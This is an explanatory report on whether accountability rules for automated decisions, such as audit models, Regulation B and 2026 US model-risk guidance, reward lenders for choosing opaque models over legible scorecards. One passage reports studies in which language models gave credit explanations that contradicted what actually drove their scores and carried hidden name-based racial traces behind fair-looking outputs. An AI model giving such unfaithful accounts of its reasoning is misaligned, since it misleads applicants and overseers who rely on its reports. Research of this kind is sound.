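# Do accountability rules reward choosing less legible AI designs?

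## The question and what would answer it

Accountability rules for automated decisions are the laws, official guidance, audit duties and liability standards that hold someone responsible for what a system decides. Lenders, hospitals, employers and online platforms are all subject to some of them. Their systems range from a points table on a single sheet to language models with billions of parameters, and the same rule can burden the owner of one far more than the owner of another. This difference may favour less readable systems. Anyone who obtains a points table can see what its owner chose to reward and penalise, while the owner of a model that nobody can read has far fewer visible choices to defend. If rules make readable systems more burdensome to own, some organisations may drop them, and the public would then know less about the decisions that affect it.

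A design is legible if a competent outsider can read and check how it gets from input to decision. The usual example in lending is the scorecard, a table that assigns points for each fact about a person, with the decision based on the total. People make a learned model by choosing a method and a set of past cases, from which a fitting procedure produces the decision rule. Learned models can also be legible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and past offences, and a five-line points table for a similar task. A fitting algorithm produced both, though they look like the work of an experienced probation officer. A design is opaque if a competent outsider with full access to it still cannot follow it, however it was made.

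### Readable, disclosed, explained

Debates about transparency often fail to distinguish between a design that outsiders can read, a design that its owner has disclosed, and a decision that comes with an explanation. COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US bail and parole decisions, is undisclosed but probably readable. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it. By contrast, anyone can download all the numbers in an open-weight language model, but nobody can work out a decision by reading them.

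Disclosure can also be partial. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, distinguish between the people a system judges, the wider public and commercial competitors, each of whom would use the information differently. A system's owner might show an auditor information that it withholds from applicants. It can also publish error rates and the characteristics of its training data when people can't interpret the model itself.

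When a model cannot supply a readable account of a decision, a second method can produce one, called an after-the-fact explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts the question "how does the model work?" with the one these explanations address, "what else can the model tell me?" Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere would be a readable replacement for it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be wrong. It can be incomplete, omitting factors that influenced the answer, or unsound, citing factors that did not.

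Readable rules do not guarantee a useful explanation. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain denials under published rule systems, including those for admission to US public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which barred admission by itself. The explanation correctly named the assets but left out the home, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would have been denied again. In six of the seven rule systems, fixing any one problem would still have left the person denied in at least 95 percent of the denials that had two or more independent reasons. This count covers possible combinations of facts, not real applicants. A law that requires explanations is therefore a different policy from one that favours legible designs, and may do nothing to encourage such designs.

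### One lender, three designs

Suppose a lender can decide the same loans with a 12-line scorecard, boosted trees, or a language model that takes the application file as text.

To build a conventional scorecard, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe it, analysts sort each characteristic into bands and compute a "weight of evidence" for every band:

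weight of evidence = ln(share of defaulters in the band ÷ share of non-defaulters in the band)

If 30 percent of past defaulters but only 10 percent of other borrowers used most of their card limit, that band gets a weight of evidence of ln 3, or about 1.1. A regression then gives a multiplier for each characteristic, and the products become the points. An outsider with the table and the applicant's file can redo the decision by hand. But the scorecard is rigid, so using 85 percent of a card limit carries the same weight of evidence in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. This scorecard is also a learned model, because its numbers come from data. A credit committee could arrive at an identical table by setting the points by judgement, and that table would not be a learned model.

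Boosted trees are less rigid. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that ends in a small number. The fitting procedure adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the sum of the small numbers gives the estimated risk. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) use between 300 trees three questions deep and 500 trees eight deep. A tree eight questions deep can have 256 endpoints, so the larger model can have up to 128,000. An outsider with full access can check the arithmetic for one applicant, but cannot tell from the listing how the model treats applicants in general or which facts mattered most in a given refusal.

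Lenders fill that gap with attribution methods, which divide a score among the facts that went into it. Pratama and Tseng ran two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, on a system that combined four boosted models with a neural network. The methods agreed on eight of the ten most important factors but not reliably on their order. When a small, now old language model turned the attributions into prose, it reversed the direction of three of the four factors in a case the researchers audited. Attributions also depend on the comparison group, even for the same applicant and model. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in score when the comparison group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributed most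 when the group was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 percent on average.

With the language model, the lender supplies the file and an instruction and gets back a decision or a probability. An outsider can see all of these, plus any written reasoning (text produced on the way to the answer) that the lender keeps. That text may not match what drove the result. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on past loans. One model described a high debt-to-income ratio as bad for repayment, but attribution showed that high ratios raised its estimate of the chance of repayment. The three models also ranked loans less well than boosted trees, scoring 0.61 to 0.67 against the trees' 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and no training on the task,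 so the gap is a poor guide to what a lender could get from a leading model in late 2026.

Even a model whose decisions look fair can be hard to vouch for. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. Approval rates were equal, but the names left a strong trace in the models' internal states. Adding that trace back at sensitive layers could reverse nearly all decisions in one direction and few in the other. The researchers could not tie the trace to particular features. They note that lenders do not normally use language models on their own as credit models, so this third design is, for now, the least common of the three.

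### Scope, duty and exposure

The burden a rule places on a system's owner has three parts. The first is scope, the test that decides which systems the rule covers. A rule confined to systems "derived from data" would cover the boosted trees but not a scorecard whose points a committee set by hand. Another rule might cover any written set of criteria and leave out the language model.

Duty is the work required for a covered system, such as validation, explanation, notice or audit. Under Regulation B, a US credit rule, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must relate to the factors it actually scored. The scorecard's owner still has to choose a comparison, but can then subtract one column of points from another. The owner of the boosted trees must choose and defend an attribution method, and the owner of the language model may have no reliable reasons to give. Taken alone, this duty is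 harder to meet with the opaque designs.

Exposure is the chance that a system's own contents or records become evidence against its owner. Suppose the scorecard deducts points for living in certain postcodes. A claimant's lawyer who obtains the table can read that line in court. The boosted trees may use postcode just as heavily, but its effect is spread over hundreds of branches, so there is no single line to read. The legible design is then worse off, and this can happen even under general law that has no special scope test for automated systems. Judging any rule means weighing exposure against its other effects, since a heavy duty on opaque models can outweigh a good deal of exposure on legible ones.

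### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US discrimination law, exposure to liability depends heavily on what a claimant has to prove. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 U.S. Supreme Court case about promotion tests for firefighters, sets out both for employment. In an impact case, the claimant first shows the disproportion. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, but the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative. The city in *Ricci* had thrown out its test results because it feared an impact claim by minority candidates. The Court held that this was unlawful disparate treatment,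 because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An employer that notices a disparity and acts on it can therefore be liable for disparate treatment.

The first step of an impact claim needs only a count of who got approved, so it works equally well against all three of the lender's designs. A treatment claim depends on what the lender used and why. A scorecard with a line for sex nearly proves such a claim, but a language model has no such line. A legal system that relies less on impact and more on treatment therefore shifts legal risk towards organisations with readable rules, unless courts also learn to draw inferences from opacity. US lending law moved that way in April 2026, when the federal consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its rules. The trade outlet National Mortgage Professional, in *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement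 Under ECOA* (2026), interpreted the change to mean that lenders' risk now lies less in statistical outcomes and more in how they make and document decisions. The change may not last, because two organisations sued over it in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from their lawyers.

### Burden, behaviour and the rival reasons

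A rule can burden legible designs more than opaque ones without leading organisations to choose opaque ones. A lender may keep its scorecard because the extra legal review costs less than retraining its staff. It may also move to boosted trees under a rule that penalises them, because the reduction in bad loans pays for the switch. Comparing how a rule applies to the three designs mostly settles whether it burdens legible ones more, though legal exposure also depends on courts and enforcement. Showing that the rule changes which designs organisations choose requires evidence of what they did, and they have several ordinary reasons to prefer an opaque model apart from the rule.

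Accuracy is the obvious rival explanation for choosing a less legible design. Pratama and Tseng say that lenders keep boosted trees because the margin over logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards, is too large to give up, yet they also describe that margin as "material but not overwhelming". Rudin argues that the margin is usually small when the data are structured and the features meaningful; in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on the same fixed data differed by at most 1 percent. Making an opaque model more complex may also add little accuracy. At its chosen cut-off, the combined system that Pratama and Tseng built missed only six fewer defaults, out of 1,422, than a well-tuned random forest, which is also opaque. A modest gain can still be worth significant money on a large loan book, so accuracy remains a serious explanation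 in lending.

Practical constraints also favour less legible designs. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly search for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train. Computer time rarely stops a bank, but a shortage of skilled people probably matters more. Rudin points out that many organisations have no analysts trained to build a good interpretable model. By contrast, they need only a prompt to start using a language model.

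Trade secrecy and fear of gaming are strictly reasons to withhold a design, not to make it unreadable. A lender can keep a 12-line scorecard secret. But competitors and applicants can work out a short scorecard from its results, or share a leaked copy, more easily than they could with a model made of 500 trees, so an owner who cares about secrecy may still prefer the trees. A simple model may also be harder to sell. Rudin reports that the three-rule list matched COMPAS for accuracy on data from a Florida county, and sees no obvious business in selling it. Cofone and Strandburg think owners overuse the secrecy and gaming arguments. Secrecy does little for innovation, they argue, where a public buyer has already paid for the development. Gaming is a serious threat only if the criteria are loose stand-ins for what the decision-maker wants to know, people can change the facts being measured,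 the change is worth the expense or effort, and it improves their score without improving their real eligibility. For example, an applicant who becomes a safer borrower by paying down a credit card is not gaming the score.

### What different evidence can establish

Economic models can show that a firm facing audits would gain from opacity under stated assumptions about costs and penalties. They identify the conditions to look for, but not how often those conditions hold. Legal texts specify which designs a rule covers and what it requires for each, but a duty that no agency enforces has little effect in practice.

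Field records, such as regulatory filings, product registers and purchasing decisions, are the most direct evidence of behaviour. But boosted trees and language models became better and cheaper over the same years in which lawmakers were writing many of the rules, so a shift towards opaque models after a new law is weak evidence that the law caused it. Experiments address this problem by randomly assigning people to face an audit or not and recording which design they choose, but the participants seldom have a company's money or their own job at risk. Surveys reach people who do, but rely on what they are willing to say. A manager who chose an opaque model to keep damaging documents out of court has a strong incentive to say they chose it for accuracy.

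The most persuasive evidence would come from a rule that, on a known date, raised the burden on legible designs for only some organisations. Suppose those organisations then switched to opaque designs while similar ones outside the rule did not. If the accuracy and price of the available models had changed equally for both groups, it would be hard to attribute the switch to anything other than the rule. If the covered organisations instead kept legible designs such as scorecards, the claim that the rule changes behaviour would fail in that setting, even if the rule clearly burdened legible designs more than opaque ones.

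## Economic models of audits and opacity

A firm that expects audits has reasons to make its systems readable and reasons to make them hard to read. Economists have tried to work out which reasons are stronger by modeling what each choice would cost the firm. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, believe theirs is the first model in which a firm chooses how explainable its technology will be. They define explainability as how far people, whether the firm's managers or a regulator, can identify misconduct by the system. This is close to legibility, though it also covers good after-the-fact explanations.

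### What the firm pays

The firm in the model runs a system that may do something harmful or unlawful, perhaps without the firm's knowledge. A lender's model might refuse loans on forbidden grounds, for example. The firm chooses explainability x and compliance p to minimise its expected cost:

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Explainability of the system, from 0 to 1 |
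| p | Probability that the system commits no misconduct |
| C(x) | Cost of moving explainability away from x₀, the level the technology would have without regulation |
| Ψ(x, p) | Cost of reaching compliance level p, for instance through internal audits |
| m | Probability that the regulator audits the firm |
| η(x) | Probability that an audit finds misconduct that has occurred |
| F | The fine |

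C(x) is zero at x₀ and rises in both directions. It covers lost accuracy, developers' time and anything else the firm gains or loses from being readable, such as customers' trust. Ψ rises with p, and each further step towards full compliance costs more than the last. The final term is the expected fine. The firm pays a fine only if there is misconduct, an audit takes place and the audit succeeds.

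Explainability lowers Ψ, because staff who can read a system find its faults with less effort. But it may also raise η(x), the exposure that comes with a legible design, because the auditor can read the system too. A compliance officer could spot a postcode penalty in a 12-line scorecard in minutes, and so could an investigator.

The regulator chooses how often to audit, weighing the cost of audits against the harm K that misconduct does to society. Both the firm's checks and the regulator's audit happen before large-scale use, so the harm occurs only if both miss the problem.

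Suppose the fine for misconduct is $10 million, the chance of an audit is 20 percent and the chance of misconduct is 10 percent. If audits catch 20 percent of misconduct in an opaque system, its owner's expected fine is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 × $10 million, or $40,000. If they catch 90 percent in a legible system, the expected fine is $180,000. But legibility also lets the owner's staff find and fix faults. If they reduce the chance of misconduct to 2 percent, the expected fine falls to $36,000, slightly less than for the opaque system.

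Both owners face the same fine and audit rate, so which one expects to pay more in fines depends on how much misconduct occurs in each system and how often audits detect it. Audits are 4.5 times as likely to detect misconduct in the legible system, so its owner expects to pay less only if legibility cuts misconduct from 10 percent to below about 2.2 percent. If audits caught 60 percent of misconduct in the opaque system, a cut to below 6.7 percent would be enough. Even if misconduct stayed at 10 percent, the legible owner would be better off overall if readable rules saved it more than $140,000 in internal checks, after subtracting the value of any accuracy it gave up.

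### When the firm chooses opacity

Lambin and Raizonville begin with a regulator that cannot see how explainable a system is before auditing it, and so audits all firms at the same rate. They call raising explainability above x₀ investment and lowering it below x₀ obfuscation. In their Proposition 1, the firm invests if a little more explainability saves it more in compliance costs than it adds to the expected fine, and otherwise obfuscates. If legibility does not help auditors at all, it adds nothing to the expected fine, and audits always push firms towards legible designs.

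Under the simple cost curves assumed in an appendix, the firm invests if η³KF is greater than 4η′, where η′ is the rate at which detection improves as explainability rises. With the paper's illustrative values (K = 1 and F = 4), the cube of the starting detection rate must exceed the gain in detection from full explainability. If auditors start by catching 20 percent of misconduct, the firm invests only if full explainability would add less than 0.8 percentage points. If they start at 50 percent, the limit is 12.5 points. At 70 percent the limit is 34 points, more than the 30 that remain, so the firm always invests. The units are arbitrary and the curves were chosen for convenience, but the results suggest that obfuscation is most attractive where auditors are weak to begin with and legibility would help them a lot.

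Under these curves, a larger fine favours legibility, even though it also gives the firm more reason to hide violations. The firm responds to the larger fine by complying more, and a firm that mostly complies gains more from cheap internal checks than it loses from better detection. Older models of law enforcement suggest the opposite effect. As Lambin and Raizonville recount, Malik showed in 1990 that stiffer penalties can encourage offenders to spend more on avoiding detection.

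A second appendix assumes that the firm and the auditor understand the system equally well, so anything that helps one helps the other. The paper puts the threshold for investing in legibility at a two-thirds probability of compliance, but its Proposition 1 implies one half. On either figure, firms that expect to comply most of the time benefit from investing. That should be true of most established lenders and hospitals if misconduct means a clear breach of law, but perhaps not if it includes every unjustified disparity in outcomes.

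Proposition 2 concerns a technology so opaque that audits of it never succeed. The regulator therefore has no reason to audit, the firm has no reason to comply, and explainability stays at x₀. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that this accounts for the many black-box systems over which regulators have little power. But accountability rules did not cause the opacity in this case. The technology was already opaque, probably for the sake of accuracy, and the threat of audits was too weak to make the firm change it. Only obfuscation, in Lambin and Raizonville's sense, would show a rule making a firm more opaque.

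According to Proposition 3, if explainability greatly improves audits, no firm invests in it voluntarily. If the law set a minimum, every firm would then provide exactly that much.

Society would usually want more explainability than firms choose. Lambin and Raizonville show this for cases where explainability helps auditors and the fine doesn't push compliance above the level that is best for society. Better detection costs the firm money in fines but benefits everyone else.

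### Regulatory opportunism

The analysis changes if firms must reveal how explainable their systems are before the regulator decides whom to audit. Proposition 4 shows that this rule helps legible firms when legibility has no effect on the success of audits. The regulator knows that a firm with a legible system can comply more cheaply and probably does, so it audits that firm less. Firms then invest more in explainability to be audited less, and compliance rises too.

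If legibility does help audits, a regulator with a limited budget has a reason to audit legible firms more often, because it finds more misconduct per audit at firms whose systems it can read. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". In the example above, the legible firm, with a 2 percent chance of misconduct, had an expected fine of $36,000, against $40,000 for the opaque firm. If the regulator audits legible firms 30 percent of the time and opaque firms 20 percent, the legible firm's expected fine rises to $54,000 and opacity is cheaper again.

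Proposition 5 gives the conditions under which this effect dominates and mandatory disclosure reduces both explainability and compliance: the fine is small, legibility makes audits much more effective, and legibility does little to make further compliance cheaper. A large fine makes firms comply more once they know that audits work, which leaves fewer violations for an opportunistic regulator to find. The regulator in the model cannot commit to an audit policy in advance. It might prefer to promise legible firms fewer audits, but once a firm has built a legible system, auditing it is the best use of the regulator's time.

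The paper was published in a journal in December 2025 under a new title. *From Black Box to Glass Box* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2025) keeps both parts of the earlier result. Audits and transparency always encourage explainability when explainability does not affect the success of audits. But when explainability strongly improves audits, they may lead to more black-box systems, and opportunistic auditing makes this worse.

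### What the assumptions leave out

In the 2022 model, audits can miss misconduct, but the regulator never fines an innocent firm. This removes one of the main advantages of a legible design, which is that an innocent owner can use it to clear itself. Suppose auditors wrongly fined 8 percent of the innocent owners of opaque systems they audited, and no innocent owners of legible ones. In the original example, this would raise the opaque owner's expected fines by $144,000 to $184,000. The legible owner would be slightly better off at $180,000, even with no reduction in misconduct.

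Legible systems could also receive wrongful findings. A scorecard might deduct points for something that looks bad but has a lawful justification, and a court might reject that justification. So which kind of system receives more wrongful findings depends on whether investigators are more suspicious of what they can see or of what they can't.

In the model, the regulator also bears the burden of proof. Lambin and Raizonville note that requiring firms to prove their innocence would give them a much stronger incentive to be explainable. Many real rules fall between the two. US employment law, for example, divides the burden between claimant and employer in disparate impact cases.

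Other assumptions could shift the result in either direction. The firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100,000, but a manager who would lose their job over a scandal may not. The firm's own checks and the regulator's audit succeed or fail independently, although in practice a fault that is hard for one to find is probably hard for the other. The regulator's success rate in auditing an opaque system is given by η(x), and a better method of auditing such systems would change the firm's choice.

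### Auditing a model that nobody can read

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether a regulator should restrict firms to models simple enough to read in full, or allow complex ones and check them through a simplified description. In their setup, a lender builds the model, and the regulator wants something slightly different from it than the lender does, such as smaller gaps between racial groups. The regulator cannot grasp a complex model in full. It can only regress the model's scores on a few variables it chooses and require the resulting coefficients to match target values.

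In the simplest case, the two sides agree about the right prediction for each person but care about different populations. A hospital might buy a diagnostic model from a vendor whose other customers treat different patients. With enough data on each kind of patient, a sufficiently flexible model can be right for all of them, so the mix doesn't matter. A simple model has to be less accurate for some patients in order to be more accurate for others, and the vendor would choose a different balance from the hospital's. In this case, a rule requiring simple models creates a conflict that would not otherwise exist.

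The harder case is one in which they disagree about the predictions themselves. The regulator then does better by allowing complex models and checking a description of them if

error in describing the disagreement < error in describing the regulator's ideal model

where each error is the smallest mean squared error that a linear formula with a few variables can achieve. The intuition is that a simplicity rule gives the regulator complete control over a crude model. If the disagreement is narrow, the regulator can control that part alone and leave the rest of the model to the lender's skill. Simple models are the better choice when the disagreement is large and diffuse, or when a simple model would lose little.

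Blattner and colleagues also show that the regulator should use what they call a targeted check, which examines the variables that best predict where the regulator's interests differ from the lender's. If the concern is racial disparity, those are the variables most closely related to race, even if they contribute little to the score overall. Standard explanation tools instead select the variables that best summarise the model as a whole, which the paper calls an agnostic check.

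They tried both on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The models predicted default within two years. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables, while the simple one was a linear regression on five. Each audit also used five variables. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 percent.

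| Model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's preferred version | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's preferred version | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap and raised the prediction error by about 10 percent. Restricting the lender to its preferred simple model raised the error by 18 percent and left a gap of 1.79 points. Both sides would therefore choose the audited complex model over the simple one, though the lender would most prefer no audit.

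The constraint directly changes the scores. In the agnostic audit, for example, the regulator required a coefficient of 0.143 on the percentage of a person's past loans that had ever been delinquent, compared with 0.256 in the lender's own model. A delinquency percentage 10 points higher therefore added 1.1 percentage points less to a borrower's predicted chance of default.

In a second test, Blattner and colleagues modeled a regulator worried about recessions. They added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for a card, and assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. In the bad economy, the lender's simple model would have approved 67.8 percent of those who defaulted, the unaudited complex model 64.8 percent, and the complex model with a targeted audit 63.5 percent. But the unaudited complex model had a slightly larger prediction error in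 the bad economy than the regulator's preferred simple model (0.1778 against 0.1752), so allowing complexity was worthwhile for this regulator only with an audit.

These results are good evidence that a regulator can control an opaque lending model without being able to read it, but weaker evidence that legible designs perform worse. A linear regression on five variables is a very crude credit model, and a well-built scorecard with a dozen characteristics sorted into bands would probably have come closer to the trees' performance. The targeted audit also requires the regulator to know in advance which harms to look for. Five variables chosen for their link to race might not reveal a harm the regulator had not thought of, while someone reading a scorecard might notice it.

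The lender in this work prefers complex models because they predict better and never uses them to hide anything, but the finding is still relevant to the choice that Lambin and Raizonville describe. If a targeted audit raised detection in the opaque system from 20 to 80 percent, the opaque owner in the earlier example would expect to pay $160,000, compared with $180,000 for the legible owner with the same misconduct. That would remove most of the advantage of opacity, and the legible owner could eliminate the rest by reducing misconduct from 10 percent to just under 9.

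### Secrecy without misconduct

A firm may want to avoid scrutiny even if it has broken no law. Cofone and Strandburg treat the owners of decision systems as agents of the public, because the owners have legal duties to the people they judge and outsiders cannot see how well they fulfil those duties. An owner may spend too little on accuracy because nobody can tell how much better the system could have been. It may also concentrate on reducing the errors that attract blame, while neglecting others. For instance, a court official has more to fear from releasing someone who reoffends than from detaining many people unnecessarily.

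Disclosure would reveal these choices and expose the owner to liability, lost reputation and lost discretion, while the benefits would go mostly to other people. That gives owners a reason to overuse the secrecy and gaming arguments. Cofone and Strandburg also expect owners to use technical opacity as an excuse for withholding things that people could understand, such as the system's objective and the data behind it. Some of the systems kept secret are readable. New York City, for example, does not tell parents how its school admissions lottery works, and officials cite trade secrecy and the risk of gaming.

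They add that designers "may strategically choose technically opaque systems" for jobs that transparent ones could do nearly as well. This is the behaviour that matters most here, but they infer it from incentives and do not measure how often it happens. Their reasoning does broaden the earlier model. If F includes embarrassment and loss of discretion as well as legal penalties, and misconduct includes mediocre work, the chance of having something to hide could be much higher than 10 percent. A firm with little to fear from the law might still prefer opacity.

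Selbst and colleagues made a counterargument in 2024, which Cofone and Strandburg quote. They argued that designers would build more transparently if courts showed that they were willing to examine design choices closely, because transparency would reduce the cost of litigation. On this view, opacity is a good defence only while judges accept "nobody can explain it" as an answer, and an owner who expects to have to justify a model in court will want one that their own witnesses understand.

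### Duties to disclose and the decision to test

An older line of economic research studies firms that can choose whether to learn about their own products. Matthews and Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that requiring sellers to disclose their test results can leave buyers with less information, because sellers may stop testing.

A duty to disclose test results can discourage a seller from running a test that it would have run if disclosure were voluntary. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good, and worth $100 to buyers, or bad, and worth $40. A test costs the seller $10. If the seller must disclose any result it has, buyers know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they offer $70, the average value. Testing would also bring an average price of $70, but the seller would be out the $10 cost, so it doesn't test. If disclosure is voluntary and buyers can't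 tell whether a silent seller has tested, they suspect it is hiding a bad result and offer only $40. The seller then does better to test and disclose only a good result, which earns it $60 on average after the cost of the test.

Some testing is not worth its cost. The seller in this example ends up with $60 instead of $70, and the $10 is wasted if the result is used only to set the price. Shavell made this point in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), which found that sellers who are free to stay silent may test too much. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), applied the analysis to dangerous products, where the information is more clearly useful. They again found that firms learn more about risks when they can withhold bad news. The difference disappeared under strict liability, because a firm that must pay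 for any harm its product causes, even if it was not careless, gains nothing by hiding a risk.

Automated decisions are a close parallel in one respect, because the owner of a model with 500 boosted trees may not know whether it treats women worse until someone tests it. A duty to hand over existing test results therefore gives the owner a reason not to test. The owner of a scorecard has less room for ignorance, because they already know the points table and a duty to disclose what they know would cover it even without a test. Requiring the test, and not just disclosure of existing results, removes this difference.

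The parallel is weak in another respect. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers in these models test because buyers pay less if a seller discloses nothing. Loan applicants and job seekers rarely have that kind of power. Few borrowers would turn down a loan because the lender had published no bias tests, so lenders might not test whether disclosure is voluntary or required. Disclosure duties would then discourage little testing, because few lenders would have tested voluntarily.

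### What would have to be measured

Whether audits favour opaque or legible designs depends on quantities that none of these models estimates. The credit data show what an audit can achieve when the regulator knows what to look for, but they do not measure how often real auditors succeed. For now, the theory gives equal support to the claims that accountability rules can reward opacity and that they can reward legibility.

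The most useful number would be the detection rate for each kind of design. Researchers could plant the same fault, such as a penalty for living in certain postcodes, in a scorecard and in a boosted-tree model, give each to several professional audit teams with the same budget, and count how many find it. If the detection rates were similar, there would be little reason to choose the less legible design to hide misconduct. If the systems had no other misconduct, researchers could also count false alarms, which Lambin and Raizonville's model rules out.

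The same faults could also be given to the firms' own compliance staff to find. If legibility helps them as much as it helps outside auditors, and they correct what they find, misconduct should fall. The hours they spend searching would give a rough estimate of the reduction in Ψ, which could be compared with the accuracy lost by using the simpler model. That loss should be measured using the best legible design available, not a five-variable regression.

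Testing for regulatory opportunism would require an agency's records, ideally from an agency that chose some of its audits by lottery. If its discretionary audits fell on firms with legible systems more heavily than the lottery audits did, after adjusting for complaints and past violations, the agency would be auditing those firms more because their systems are easier to read. A higher audit rate alone would not be enough evidence, because owners of legible systems might have attracted more complaints. Comparing how often audits succeed would be misleading, since audits of legible systems should uncover more even if the misconduct is the same.

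## Credit scoring rules compared across designs

US regulators changed two of the main rules on credit models in April 2026. On 17 April, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage models and changed its scope. Five days later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which changed lenders' legal exposure. The regulation still requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In Europe, two court rulings have settled much of what a credit agency must explain to the people it scores.

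Some credit scoring rules treat a scorecard that a committee set by judgement differently from one that analysts fitted to past loans, so this section adds a fourth design to the example of the lender with three.

### Which designs count as models

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) covers how banks develop, test, monitor and document their models. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from data. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no such theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

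The guidance therefore does not cover the committee's scorecard if its points rest on judgement. It does cover the fitted scorecard, because a regression produced the points, although the owner could argue that a 12-line table is too simple to count as "complex". It clearly covers the boosted trees. It does not cover the language model if that counts as generative AI, a term the agencies do not define. A bank that used a language model only to output a probability of default might have to ask the agencies whether the guidance applies.

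SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that was replaced in 2026, covered more methods. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and it covered methods based on expert judgement as long as the output was a number. It probably covered a committee's scorecard. The 2026 change therefore removed one of the most legible designs from the guidance along with the least legible one, and left the two in between covered.

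Guidance for US banks now covers fitted scorecards but not language models. On paper, this is the clearest case in US lending of a scope test that favours an opaque design over a legible one. But a bank could also avoid the guidance by writing its scoring rules by hand.

The advantage of being outside the guidance is small. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poorly managed models. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not apply to nonbank lenders. The 2011 version was more demanding. Sullivan & Cromwell note that it called for a review of every model at least once a year and tied its advice to "supervisory expectations". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American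 Banker, points out that Congress's audit office concluded the 2011 version was legally a rule.

Under the guidance, the owner of the trees has more work to do than the owner of the fitted scorecard, but doesn't need to make the trees readable. The agencies treat complexity as a source of risk and suggest testing complex models more rigorously. They also accept that checking a model's theory may be impractical for some designs, and allow banks to use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models instead.

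The excluded tools are still supervised, since the agencies tell banks to use their ordinary risk management to decide what controls those tools need. The agencies also promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in June that examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

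In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it lists credit decisions among their uses. The OCC suggests rating risk by the consequences of failure and the degree of human oversight, not by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could therefore rank as riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The lender's designs all decide the same loans, so the consequences of failure would be the same for each. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as another possible factor. That factor would count against the language model. Like SR 26-2, the framework sets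 no enforceable standards. Still, a national bank probably could not avoid examiners' questions by choosing a language model.

### Reasons for refusal

The duty to explain refusals has more force, and it binds every creditor, bank or not, whatever design it uses. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

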